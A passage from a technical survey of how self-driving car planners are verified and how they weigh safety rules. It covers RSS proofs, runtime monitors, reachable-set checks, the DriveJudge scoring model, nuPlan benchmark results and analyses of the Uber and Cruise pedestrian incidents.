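The machine-checked proof covers only motion along the lane, so it excludes the part of RSS that matters most for passing a cyclist. Strauss and Mitsch leave sideways motion for later work because a car can reverse its sideways direction without stopping, which breaks the structure of their argument. They also leave out tyre friction, which would make the equations much harder.

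The program that runs in a car can also differ from the verified model. To connect the two, Strauss and Mitsch fix the choices that the model leaves open, for example by making the car always accelerate as hard as permitted. They prove that the resulting controller does only what the model allows, then translate it into Python using rules they proved correct under the simplifying assumption that computer arithmetic is exact. If a test of the translated program ends in a collision, the original model must contain the same flaw.

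Strauss and Mitsch also derive monitors from the proof, which are programs that check during a drive whether events still match the model. For the following distance, the monitor accepts a step if the gap is safe and both accelerations are within their limits, or if the gap is too short and the rear car is braking hard enough. In one simulation, they gave the rear car a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one time step too long. The monitor raised an alarm while correct braking would still have prevented the collision that followed.

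The monitor's alarm does not always come in time. If the lead car brakes at 9 m/s² although the model allows at most 8, the monitor detects the violation, but the proof no longer applies and the rear car may already be too close. The monitor helps to show whether the model matches real driving, but only for the moments it has checked.

Engineers can also write monitors in signal temporal logic. For the rule "always keep at least the safe distance", the degree of violation is the largest shortfall during the drive. If the safe distance stays at 40.4 m and the measured gaps are 45, 41 and 38 m, the car breaks the rule by 2.4 m. A planner can use this number to compare trajectories before the car follows one, and to record any violation afterwards.

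### What a car ought to do, according to its weights

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, use logic to work out which obligations follow from the values that designers give to outcomes. Standard verification logics deal with necessity and possibility. They do not fit obligations, because whatever is necessary is true, but a car that ought to change lanes may fail to do so. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore use the philosopher John Horty's logic, which distinguishes between what will happen, what the car can do, what it ensures, and what it ought to ensure.

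In this logic, every possible future has a value. Each action the car can take leaves a range of futures open, because other road users act too. One action dominates another if it is better whatever the others do, and an action is optimal if no other action dominates it. The car ought to ensure something if every optimal action guarantees it.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas turned this definition into a model checker. It takes a finite model of a controller, with a weight on each step, and a possible obligation. For each action the car could take now, it calculates the lowest and highest values that could result. It discards any action whose highest value is below another action's lowest, then checks whether every remaining action guarantees what the obligation requires.

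Suppose, with invented values, that a car joining a motorway can either yield or not. Yielding leads to a value between 8 and 10 and never to a collision. Not yielding leads to a value between 2 and 7, where 2 is a collision. Yielding is the only optimal action, so the car ought to avoid a collision. If the designers then give more weight to arriving early, and the best result of not yielding rises from 7 to 9, the two ranges overlap and both actions are optimal. Because one of those actions may end in a collision, the car is no longer obliged to avoid one, even though a collision still has a value of 2.

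Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found the same effect in a controller from the literature for joining and leaving a motorway. They added a choice between yielding and not yielding, and a second driver who might respond aggressively. When yielding had a heavy weight, the car had an obligation to avoid a collision in the next step. When they changed the weights so that not yielding was also optimal, this obligation disappeared and the car gained permission to drive aggressively. In another test, they imagined that the car was an ambulance and found that weights favouring courteous cruising removed its permission to leave the motorway early.

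These results are useful for anyone who has to inspect a planner with weights, since it is very hard to tell from the weights alone what the car is obliged to do. But the tool shows only that a controller has an obligation, not that it will fulfil it. It also can't show that the weights are right, because it derives the obligations from them. Finally, something counts as an obligation only if the car can guarantee it alone. With the unmodified controller, the car had no obligation to avoid collisions in almost all states, because another driver could always hit it.

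Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used the same logic to show that, under their formalisation, RSS allows self-driving cars to facilitate accidents between others, which they call undesirable. An RSS car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each other car and obeys the strictest one. This keeps the calculation fast and prevents contradictory demands, but the car takes no responsibility for accidents between two other cars. For example, it could brake repeatedly, so that the driver behind has to brake too and is hit by a third car. In the logic, a car counts as helping to cause such an accident if it could refrain from doing so and does not.

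If every driver kept the RSS distance, the chain of braking cars would stop without a collision. The objection applies to roads where some drivers follow too closely, which are the roads self-driving cars will use.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also had trouble with the wording of other rules. One literal version of the right-of-way rule forbids a car to proceed unless everyone else has given way. If a car cannot avoid proceeding because it is sliding on a wet road, this version obliges it to make everyone else give way. They replaced it with a rule that a car must not proceed unless it has been given the right of way, and added that somebody must be given it, since otherwise nobody could move. They found the rules on limited visibility and on avoiding accidents too vague to formalise.

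### Checking every lawful movement

RSS relies on other people behaving reasonably. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, object that people may not, and that RSS lacks a formal specification that software could use to check a trajectory during a drive. Their method checks each planned trajectory during the drive against everything that other road users could lawfully do. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call the resulting guarantee legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules.

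The check uses reachable sets. For each other road user, the software calculates every position they could occupy at each moment, given possible measurement errors, limits on acceleration and the traffic rules. It does the same for the car itself, allowing for sensor noise and imperfect steering. If the car's set never overlaps with another road user's during the trajectory, no collision is possible under these assumptions.

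The areas grow quickly and may cover the whole road after a few seconds, so a car often could not find a trajectory that is verified for its entire plan. Pek and Althoff therefore verify only the start of the intended trajectory and attach an emergency trajectory to it, which might end with the car stopped in a safe place. The emergency trajectory branches off at the last moment when the software can still guarantee a way out.

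While the car drives the verified start of its trajectory, the software searches for a new verified start and emergency trajectory. The passengers notice nothing unless the search fails, in which case the car follows the emergency trajectory it already has. The same method can repair a trajectory that fails the check, because the software keeps the safe part and replaces the rest.

Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, assume that other vehicles do not reverse in their lane, do not move into a lane for the opposite direction, and stop accelerating at a set speed. If a road user violates one of these assumptions, the software drops it for that road user and calculates a larger area that they could reach. In the paper's tests, vehicles could accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s² and pedestrians at up to 0.6 m/s².

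The acceleration limit assumed for pedestrians, 0.6 m/s², is low. At that rate, someone standing on the kerb can move 0.3 m in one second and 1.2 m in two. A person who sets off at 2 m/s² moves a metre in the first second and leaves the predicted area almost at once. A higher limit would account for this person, but the car would also slow down for many more people who are only standing there. Pek and Althoff also assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view, so the guarantee does not apply if a perception network mistakes a dog for part of the street.

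The method seems to work well within these assumptions. Pek and Althoff ran it on a BMW 7 Series and tested it with random steering and acceleration commands. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues tested it on critical situations recorded in city traffic. The car drove only safe trajectories even when the planner that proposed them did not account for other traffic, so the guarantee evidently comes from the check and not from the planner.

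Unlike the Munich planner, a check based on reachable sets rules out a trajectory whether the lawful movement that would cause a collision is likely or has a one-in-a-million chance. In the cyclist example, if the assumptions let the cyclist use the whole lane, the car cannot pass without leaving that lane completely. If they limit how quickly the cyclist can move sideways, both passes might be acceptable. The check does not compare the risks to the cyclist, the occupant and the oncoming driver.

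Legal safety is also a standard for assigning blame. Pek and Althoff consider it an advantage that a manufacturer could show, after a collision, that someone else broke a traffic rule. That is useful in court, but a child who runs into the road has also broken a rule, and most people would want the car to do more than avoid being at fault. The software responds to rule-breaking once it detects it, but it may have no verified way to avoid a collision at the moment someone first breaks a rule.

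### Searching for failures with a rulebook

Complete driving software, with its neural networks for perception and prediction, is usually too complicated to prove much about, so engineers search it for failures instead, a method called falsification. They describe a family of situations, for example one in which another car approaches a junction at 7 to 10 m/s and the tested car starts braking when something is within 10 to 20 m. A search program picks values from these ranges, runs a simulation and measures how badly the car did. It then uses the results to choose values likely to produce a worse result.

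This requires a way to judge which of two failures is worse. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha et al., 2021) uses a rulebook, so the search prefers violations of more important rules. But if two simulations break different rules that the rulebook doesn't rank against each other, comparing them doesn't guide the search.

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for driving software, uses a scoring method that always gives an answer, taken from earlier work by Chang and others. Each violated rule has a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of rules with lower priority, and the score is the sum of these weights. In the paper's example, a rule against collisions ranks above three others, so its weight is 2³ = 8. The next rule ranks above two others and has a weight of 4. The last two rank above no others and have a weight of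 1 each. A car that hits something and leaves too little room on its right scores 8 + 1 = 9.

With powers of two as weights, breaking one rule always adds more to the score than breaking all the lower-ranked rules together. In the example, 8 is more than 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. Finite weights reproduce the ranking exactly here because the score depends only on which rules the car broke, not how badly, so a light touch and a fatal crash both add 8.

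The score imposes an order on rules that the rulebook leaves unranked. Suppose the rulebook does not rank the cyclist's safety against the oncoming driver's, but lists three comfort rules below the cyclist's and none below the driver's. Endangering the cyclist then scores 8 and endangering the driver scores 1. Adding a fourth comfort rule below the cyclist's safety would raise the 8 to 16, although nobody has decided that cyclists matter more. The score would therefore be a misleading measure of how ethically a planner drives, but it does little harm if it only guides a search, since the search will still find failures of both kinds eventually.

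A search can show that the simulated car breaks its rules by finding a failure, but finding none does not prove that the car always follows them, because the next set of values might have produced a failure.

### Whether ethical planners come with safety guarantees

The theorems about weighted and ranked planners do not rule out collisions, although planners that optimise an ethical objective are often said to come with safety guarantees. Censi and colleagues showed how designers can extend a rulebook without reversing its preferences. The results of Penlington and colleagues, Halder and colleagues, and Wongpiromsarn concern how closely a computed plan follows the ranking. All of these results would still hold if someone ranked the passengers' comfort above pedestrians' lives.

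The Munich planner's maximum acceptable risk is not a guarantee, because the planner exceeds this limit when no trajectory stays below it. The limit also applies only to estimated risk, which depends on a neural network's predictions, and collisions still happened in the simulations. W-SQP treats collision avoidance as a soft constraint, and its developers do not claim formal safety. Halder and colleagues provide a manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision if nobody approves the ranked plan, so any guarantee comes from that manoeuvre rather than from the ranking.

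Making collision avoidance a hard constraint would not be enough either, because the optimiser cannot find a solution once every trajectory leads to a collision. Pek and Althoff address this by defining a safe state as one from which the car can reach another safe state without a collision. A car that moves only between such states can always continue without a collision, as long as the assumptions hold. Engineers could give an ethical planner the same guarantee by adding a check of this kind, but the planner's weights or rankings would not contribute to the guarantee.

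In the 40.4 m following distance example, each of the three claims needs a different kind of evidence. A theorem prover can show that a car which obeys the formula will not hit the car in front. Brake tests and traffic records can show whether the car achieves 4 m/s² in the rain and how often the car in front brakes harder than 8 m/s². No proof or measurement can show that 40.4 m is the right distance to keep. A longer gap protects people from rarer events but takes up road space and slows everyone down, so somebody has to decide how much space and delay the added protection is worth.

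### Vetoing an adaptive planner

Engineers can verify a fixed planner once, but a planner that keeps learning may behave differently after it is verified. A runtime check avoids this problem because it needs only the trajectory, however the planner produced it. Pek and colleagues place their check between the planner and the controller that steers the car. Engineers can then change or retrain the planner without certifying it again, and they can use machine learning, which is hard to certify.

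Wang and Althoff use the same arrangement for a planner trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error). A safety layer checks the planner's intended trajectory against the areas that other road users could reach. The car follows only trajectories that the layer accepts, and the layer keeps an emergency trajectory ready in case the planner proposes nothing safe. This is stronger than training a planner to keep its average penalty below a limit, because a planner can meet that limit and still do something dangerous on a particular drive.

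The veto does not determine which of the acceptable trajectories the car should take. Suppose the check accepts all three options in the cyclist example. A planner that has learned to squeeze past cyclists when it is late will then do so every time it is late, and the check will never stop it. If the planner proposes several trajectories, Pek and colleagues' framework checks each one and uses a cost function to choose the best of those that pass. The weights in that cost function raise the same questions about who chose them.

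A stricter check leaves the planner fewer options. If the check rejects both ways of passing the cyclist, the car waits, whatever the planner has learned about fairness or delay. Engineers then make the real ethical decision when they set the assumptions about how cyclists and oncoming drivers may move, though they may think of those assumptions as purely technical.

Pek and colleagues choose the emergency trajectory with the least acceleration and jerk among those that avoid every reachable area, so their choice accounts for passengers' comfort but not for how risk is shared. The responses RSS prescribes, by contrast, can be quite harsh on comfort and fuel efficiency, according to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to its logic. Either kind of response can involve sudden braking, and a driver behind who fails to stop in time would be legally at fault but could still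 be badly hurt.

A veto also does not help the car choose when every option is unsafe. If an oncoming driver swerves into the car's lane and no trajectory passes the check, the check rejects them all without identifying the least bad one. The car then needs a weighting or ranking of possible collisions. Otherwise, its fallback software determines what it does.

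## Where fixed weights and rankings go wrong

Engineers set a planner's weights, thresholds and priorities before the car encounters the traffic in which it will use them. The car may follow them exactly, even provably, and still drive badly because they don't suit the situation. This can happen in several ways, and each needs a different fix.

### Four kinds of failure

A fixed ranking cannot handle a rule that only sometimes applies. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded drive in which a car crosses a double yellow line to get past a stopped truck. A lane-keeping rule counts this as a violation, but the people who reviewed the clip judged it reasonable. If lane keeping ranks above progress, the car waits for as long as the truck stands there, but if the order is reversed, the car also crosses the line to pass someone who is merely slow.

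A threshold chosen for one set of conditions may not suit the conditions the car meets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers require a gap of 1.5 m when passing a cyclist because this keeps the chance of contact in calm weather at the 2.3% calculated earlier. If a gusty crosswind raises the standard deviation of the cyclist's sideways position from 0.75 m to 1 m, the chance rises to 6.7%. The same problem can affect the fixed weight on delay that decided whether the car waited behind the cyclist in the earlier example, and the tolerances that a ranking needs.

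A planner may lack a rule altogether. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tests planners on simulated roads built from maps of Moscow, with rules for 34 traffic signs. In some tests, the shortest route leads past a no-entry sign, while a longer route is legal. A planner passes only if it obeys the sign and reaches its destination. Standard planners, which had no explicit rules for the signs, unsurprisingly passed only 2.9% to 9.0% of the tests. Such planners can still score well on avoiding collisions and reaching their destinations.

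Finally, the planner may apply a correct rule to wrong information. If the perception software reads a 30 km/h sign as 80, the planner follows its speed rule while driving past a school at 80 km/h. Changing the weights or the ranking would not help, and a log of rule violations would not show the mistake, because the car stayed within the limit the planner was given.

### Letting a model choose which rules apply

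Sun and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA developed DriveJudge, which scores driving after the fact. It uses a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in both images and text, to identify which rules apply in a given scene.

The researchers compared it with EPDMS, a widely used score with fixed weights. Both use the same seven rules. Three are hard rules, which can pull the whole score towards zero: avoid collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the permitted direction. The other four are soft rules, which the score averages: keep enough time before a possible collision, keep to the lane, make progress and drive comfortably. Each rule m gives the driving a score sₘ between 0 and 1, and each soft rule has a fixed weight wₘ. DriveJudge adds a gate gₘ, which is 1 if the model considers the rule useful in this scene and 0 if it does not:

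S = [product of (gₘ·sₘ + 1 − gₘ) over the hard rules] × [sum of gₘ·wₘ·sₘ / sum of gₘ·wₘ over the soft rules]

A rule counts as usual when its gate is 1. When its gate is 0, a soft rule drops out of both the top and the bottom of the fraction, and a hard rule's factor becomes 1, so neither kind affects the result.

The stopped truck example shows the effect, again with invented numbers. Suppose the soft rules have weights of 5 for time to collision, 5 for progress, 2 for lane keeping and 2 for comfort. The car scores 1 on all of them except lane keeping, where it scores 0. It scores 0.5 on the hard rule, driving in the permitted direction, because it briefly used the oncoming lane. With every gate at 1, the total score is 0.5 × 12/14 = 0.43. If the model switches off both lane keeping and driving direction, the score rises to 1 × 12/12 = 1. If it switches off lane keeping alone, the score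 rises only to 0.5, so the hard rule causes most of the reduction here.

To find out which score agrees better with people, Sun and colleagues used a public collection of more than 300,000 driving clips, each 20 seconds long. They scored the human drivers by the fixed rules and picked out stretches where the drivers did badly. Annotators then judged whether the driving in 10,732 stretches was reasonable in its context, and the researchers cut these stretches into 33,577 two-second windows. About 15% of the windows showed unreasonable driving, such as running a red light or creeping too close to pedestrians on a right turn.

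The main measure is the AUC, or area under the curve. If someone picks one reasonable and one unreasonable window at random, the AUC is the chance, in per cent, that the reasonable one has the higher score. Guessing gives 50 and a perfect score gives 100. On 1,083 test windows, 23.3% of them unreasonable, the results were:

| Method | Trained on the annotators' judgements | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights (EPDMS) | no | 57.7 |
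| GPT-5.4 scores the driving directly | no | 48.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 scores the driving directly | no | 56.6 |
| Small model chooses the rules | no | 56.1 |
| Small model scores the driving directly | yes | 68.7 |
| Small model chooses the rules (DriveJudge-2B) | yes | 78.0 |
| Larger model chooses the rules (DriveJudge-8B) | yes | 78.9 |

Fixed weights did only slightly better than guessing. DriveJudge did far better, although it still put about one pair in five in the wrong order. Flexibility did not help by itself, since the small model that chose the rules scored slightly below the fixed weights before training. The gain came from training it on thousands of human judgements. The hand-written rules also helped, since the trained model did much better when it chose among them than when it scored the driving by itself.

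The researchers looked for clips in which human driving scored badly on the rules, so they tested the fixed score mainly on moments it had already penalised. The AUC of 57.7 means that, among such moments, the score was poor at separating bad driving from harmless exceptions. It does not measure how well the score works in ordinary traffic, because a fixed score would get no credit in this test for correctly giving full marks to uneventful drives.

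Sun and colleagues also scored eight modern planners on a standard benchmark with both methods. Every planner scored higher under DriveJudge, with the best rising from 0.865 to 0.924. But the two methods ranked the planners in nearly the same order, with only third and fourth place swapped, so an engineer choosing between these planners could have used either score with much the same result.

The model also learned to choose rules less directly than the formula suggests. Annotators never said which rules applied, so the researchers inferred it. If a window was reasonable but scored below a threshold on some rule, they labelled that rule irrelevant there. In unreasonable windows, they labelled all seven rules relevant. Since the images show the path the car takes, the model may partly have learned to recognise good driving and then switch off any rules that would lower the driving's score.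 The model is instructed to count the collision rule whenever other road users or obstacles are visible, but the labels can switch off even that rule if the annotators approved of the driving.

The method still depends on human choices, since people wrote the seven rules, fixed the weights of the soft ones, and tuned the thresholds to match the annotators' opinions. Sun and colleagues also ran no closed-loop tests, in which a planner would drive by the adjusted score and its actions would affect what happened next. If a planner can switch off a rule when that is convenient, it might do this much more often than a judge would.

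In a second test, the two methods had to pick the better trajectory in each of 862 pairs. An AI model labelled the preferred trajectories, people checked the labels, and Sun and colleagues removed pairs without a clear winner. DriveJudge matched the labels in 82.8% of the pairs and the fixed weights in 56.5%. Picking the trajectory closer to the one the human driver took matched them in 70.5%.

A planner most needs a good ranking when rules conflict, but deciding which of two relevant rules comes first seems to be harder for a model than deciding whether a rule is relevant. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 AI models on multiple-choice questions about traffic rules in five countries. The easiest questions involved one rule, and the hardest involved two that conflicted, with one requiring an action that the other forbade. Accuracy fell as the questions combined more rules,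 and it fell most when rules conflicted. Thirty human drivers answered more than 98% of a sample correctly. Newer models may do better, and training on similar questions helped considerably.

### Planners in more realistic traffic

Preset rules may also perform better in simulation than they would on the road, because the other simulated cars behave too simply. Much of the evidence comes from nuPlan, a benchmark built from about 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each 15-second test produces a score from 0 to 100 that combines progress, time to collision and comfort using fixed weights. The score is zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the drivable area.

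In its standard reactive mode, the other vehicles use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Each one follows the centre of its lane and adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead. It doesn't respond to a car trying to merge from the next lane, and may brake too hard once that car is in front of it. A planner can exploit this predictable behaviour.

Two research groups have replaced this traffic with models trained on recorded driving. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) used a model called SMART, which predicts how vehicles move much as a language model predicts the next word. Over eight seconds, its vehicles differed from the recorded ones by an average of 0.75 m, compared with 9.6 m for IDM vehicles. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and turns it step by step into plausible movements. The model controlled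 only the vehicles that interacted most with the self-driving car, and the rest replayed the recording.

Both groups tested several of the same planners on nuPlan's set of hard scenarios. PDM-Closed, the strongest rule-based planner, proposes several trajectories along the lane, simulates each one and drives the one that scores best. PDM-Hybrid adds a learned component. PlanTF and Diffusion Planner learned by imitating human drivers, and CaRL learned by trial and error. The table shows each score in simple traffic, followed by the score in learned traffic:

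| Planner | Type | Hagedorn and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | rules | 76 → 74 | 75 → 67 |
| IDM | rules | 62 → 55 | 62 → 57 |
| PDM-Hybrid | rules and learning | 76 → 72 | 76 → 67 |
| PlanTF | imitation | 59 → 58 | 60 → 73 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 68 → 63 | 69 → 76 |
| CaRL | trial and error | 85 → 82 | not tested |
| Replay of the human drive | – | 69 → 64 | 69 → 86 |

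The two studies' scores in simple traffic almost match, so the differences between them must come mostly from the new traffic. The rule-based planners lost points in both studies. But the planners that imitate people lost points in one study and gained a lot in the other, enough to overtake PDM-Closed.

The last row, a replayed human drive, suggests a reason. The replay cannot react to anyone, so it does well only if the traffic around it stays close to what really happened. Its score of 86 suggests that traffic in nuPlan-R did, which would help planners trained on recorded drivers. Both the replay and the imitators scored lower in SMART's traffic. Hajieghrary and colleagues give another partial explanation, that some benchmark rules reward resemblance to the recorded driver. Their own controller lost an average of 10.1 points to the human replay on two such rules, compared with 0.04 on the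 16 others. However, the nuPlan score, as Hagedorn and colleagues describe it, has no obvious term of this kind.

Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that imitation planners lose more points in easy scenes and rule-based planners lose more in hard ones. In a general set of mostly easy scenes, rule-based planners lost an average of 2.0 points and imitation planners lost 5.2. In the hard scenes, rule-based planners lost 4.5 and imitation planners lost 2.8. But the rule-based average covers only two planners, and in the hard scenes the simple IDM planner lost 7 points while PDM-Closed lost only 2. The benchmark's designers had also picked the hard scenes by running PDM-Closed and keeping those where it did worst. This put PDM-Closed at a disadvantage, but it still came second, behind CaRL.

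The results changed again in a harder test, which involved lane changes in increasingly dense traffic. At the highest density, switching to SMART's traffic cut CaRL's score from 66 to 29 and PDM-Closed's from 62 to 46. Two imitation planners fell from 61 to 0. The simple IDM planner, which ranked only in the middle in the other tests, scored highest, at 53. Rule-based planners tended to fail in milder ways, such as not changing lanes. There were only ten scenarios at each density, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the pattern is plausible because a rule-based planner still follows its rules in an unfamiliar scene, while a learned planner may do almost anything.

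These studies test driving skill more than fairness. Both use their own fixed weights to grade planners, so they cannot show whether those weights are right. They also provide little evidence about the people most at risk. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, explains that its pedestrians and cyclists do not react to the car because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model. Hagedorn and colleagues replaced only the vehicles, so their tests do not include a cyclist who wobbles or brakes when a car comes too close.

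### What went wrong on the road

Investigations of real incidents can show whether preset parameters or priorities caused harm. The incidents below show how the four kinds of failure combine. They don't test the academic planners described above, because nothing in the records links the cars to those planners.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the software did. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) and detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a cyclist. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing. It treated unknown objects as stationary. It also did not predict where pedestrians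 were heading unless they were near a crosswalk, and there was none at that spot.

These are failures of perception and prediction, although the treatment of pedestrians away from crosswalks was also a preset assumption. The preset emergency parameters took effect 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. After that second, the car braked if it could still prevent the collision within both limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because the design did not allow maximum braking just to reduce the severity of an impact.

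On a rough calculation, the limit on how quickly braking could build up may have mattered more than the limit on how hard the car could brake. Suppose the car was doing 19 m/s and was 22 m from her when the software recognised the danger. Braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 26 km/h, compared with the actual 39 mph (63 km/h). If braking had built up at only 5 m/s³, the car would still have hit her at about 54 km/h.

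Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay made some sense if the operator was watching the road, but this operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it also criticised Uber's supervision of its operators. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because its radars could have interfered with Uber's sensors, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Preset parameters were thus partly at fault, but perception, prediction and the company's safety practices had failed before those parameters took effect.

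The Cruise incident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 is a clearer case of a rule being applied to wrong information. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard and steered to the right but still hit her. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the company's software chose what to do after a collision based on the type of collision, the other road users involved and the apparent severity. Often the car would pull over out of traffic, but sometimes it would stay where it was. Here the software mistook the impact for one from the side, and after an initial stop the car tried to pull over with the woman pinned underneath. California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at 7 mph (11 km/h), which probably made her injuries worse (Anchorage Daily News, 2023).

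Pulling over after a minor side collision is sensible, since a stopped car can cause further crashes. But a car that wrongly moves may crush someone, which is far worse than blocking a lane without need. In Chan and colleagues' example of the dog and the street, too, the most probable class was not the safest one to act on. If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking the lane without need, the car should move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below about 0.1%. The recall report describes a wrong classification, but a rule that gave more weight to the worse mistake might have kept the car still despite that error.

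Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, was more broadly concerned about how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. It had two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and found two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

In 2025, Waymo's robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, and Waymo recalled its software that December. American law requires drivers to stop while a school bus shows its red lights, and few people would want a planner to weigh this rule against delay. A badly chosen weight therefore seems a less likely cause here than in the other incidents. But the violations alone do not show whether the software missed the signals, lacked a rule for that position on the road, or wrongly determined that the car could proceed.

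### The case for keeping fixed rules

The incidents also support the use of preset rules, because investigators could tell what had happened. The NTSB could identify the one-second delay and the two braking limits, and Uber could change them. Uber's software now uses the maximum allowed braking to soften a crash it cannot avoid, and it keeps an object's tracking history when the object's class changes. Cruise updated its collision detection and reported that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. If a single neural network had turned camera images directly into steering and braking, there might have been no specific rule to correct. Retraining might have fixed the behaviour, but it could also have changed other behaviours.

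Hajieghrary and colleagues make a similar argument for their controller, which logs every violation, and they point out that learned planners offer little comparable for an inspector to check. Errors in the car's perception can make the log wrong, as the misread speed sign shows. But the log lets an inspector tell a bad priority from a bad measurement, provided the car also stores its sensor data.

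Engineers can also add a missing rule without rebuilding the planner. Smirnova and colleagues added explicit constraints for traffic signs, such as hard braking before a stop line, to eight existing planners. They then used the successful drives to train PlanT-2, a planner that learns by imitation, and gave it the signs as an input. Its pass rate rose from 5.9% to 72.3%. The test used new maps but the same types of sign as the training, so the result doesn't show how the planner would handle other types. More than a quarter of the tests still ended in a violation or a failure to arrive.

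Fixed rules also do well in benchmarks. An early version of PDM-Hybrid, which combines a rule-based planner with a learned one, won the 2023 nuPlan Challenge (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023). In *CaRL* (2025), the rule-based PDM-Closed scored over 92 on nuPlan's general set of scenes, both with replayed traffic and with simple reactive traffic. CaRL, the best learned planner in that comparison, scored 91.3 and 90.6. Diffusion Planner scored 90 with replayed traffic but 83 when the other vehicles reacted.

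This record deserves some caution because PDM-Closed chooses its trajectories by measures similar to those the benchmark uses to grade them. It shows that a fixed standard can produce competent driving when the test shares that standard. On the road, a planner does not get the grading criteria in advance, and engineers can write rules only for situations that someone has foreseen or already met. Uber and Cruise, for example, each made their corrections after a car had hit a person.

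## Learning weights and priorities from data

Recordings of human driving contain many situations that the people who wrote a planner's rules did not anticipate. Several research groups therefore keep an explicit planner or scoring rule and have software learn its numbers from data. An inspector can still read the formula the car uses to compare trajectories, which isn't possible when a network learns the whole driving policy. Software can learn the rules and their thresholds, the weights, or the order of priority, but people still choose the data and decide what counts as a good result.

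### Learning rules from recorded drives

*FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) learns scoring rules from the human drives in nuPlan. A program proposes 15 trajectories, and the learned rules pick the best one. The rules are built from 83 predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about the scene or the trajectory, such as whether the car is approaching a stop sign or whether it stops. Each answer is a number between −1 and 1, positive for yes and negative for no, with clearer answers further from zero.

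Simple arithmetic then combines the answers:

| Logic | Calculation |
|---|---|
| A and B | the smaller of the two numbers |
| A or B | the larger of the two numbers |
| not A | the number with its sign reversed |
| always A | the smallest number over the whole period |
| eventually A | the largest number over the whole period |

One of the learned rules requires the car to keep to the speed limit unless it eventually overtakes. Suppose a trajectory scores −0.3 on keeping to the limit. If it scores 0.6 on overtaking, its overall score is 0.6 and it satisfies the rule. If it scores −0.8 on overtaking, its overall score is −0.3 and it violates the rule.

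At the start of training, the software joins two predicates with a weighted blend of "and" and "or", because the right operator is not yet known. With equal weights, the overtaking trajectory scores 0.5 × (−0.3) + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15. Training shifts the weights towards the operator that raises the scores of the recorded human drives, here "or". It adjusts thresholds, such as the maximum comfortable acceleration, in the same way. At the end, the software keeps the option with the largest weight for each choice and simplifies the result into if-then rules.

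The recordings contain only good driving, so a program that only raises the scores of good drives will end up with rules that accept everything. This happens because joining conditions with "or" never gives a lower score than joining them with "and", and a looser threshold never gives a lower score than a strict one. Xiong and colleagues counter this by pushing the weights towards "and" and steadily tightening the thresholds. When they switched off either measure in a test on following other cars, all the learned rules were trivial, but none were trivial with both measures at the strengths they finally chose.

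Many of the learned rules are sensible. One requires the car to stay on the drivable area. Another requires comfortable driving whenever the time to a possible collision is safe, which leaves the car free to brake hard in an emergency. But when the recordings contained little overtaking, the learned rules sometimes omitted the exception to the speed limit. Some thresholds also varied widely between training runs. The learned limit on acceleration to the right averaged 0.95 over five runs, close to the 0.98 from a user study, but its standard deviation was 0.51, so a single run could produce a very different limit.

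Xiong and colleagues compared the learned rules with the expert-written ones in PDM-Closed, the strongest rule-based planner in the earlier comparison. Here nuPlan's score runs from 0 to 1:

| Scenes | Replayed traffic: expert → learned | Reactive traffic: expert → learned |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 → 0.92 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
| Changing lanes | 0.89 → 0.92 | 0.88 → 0.91 |
| Following a vehicle | 0.94 → 0.91 | 0.96 → 0.96 |
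| Starting | 0.91 → 0.89 | 0.88 → 0.90 |
| Near vulnerable road users | 0.87 → 0.93 | 0.89 → 0.87 |

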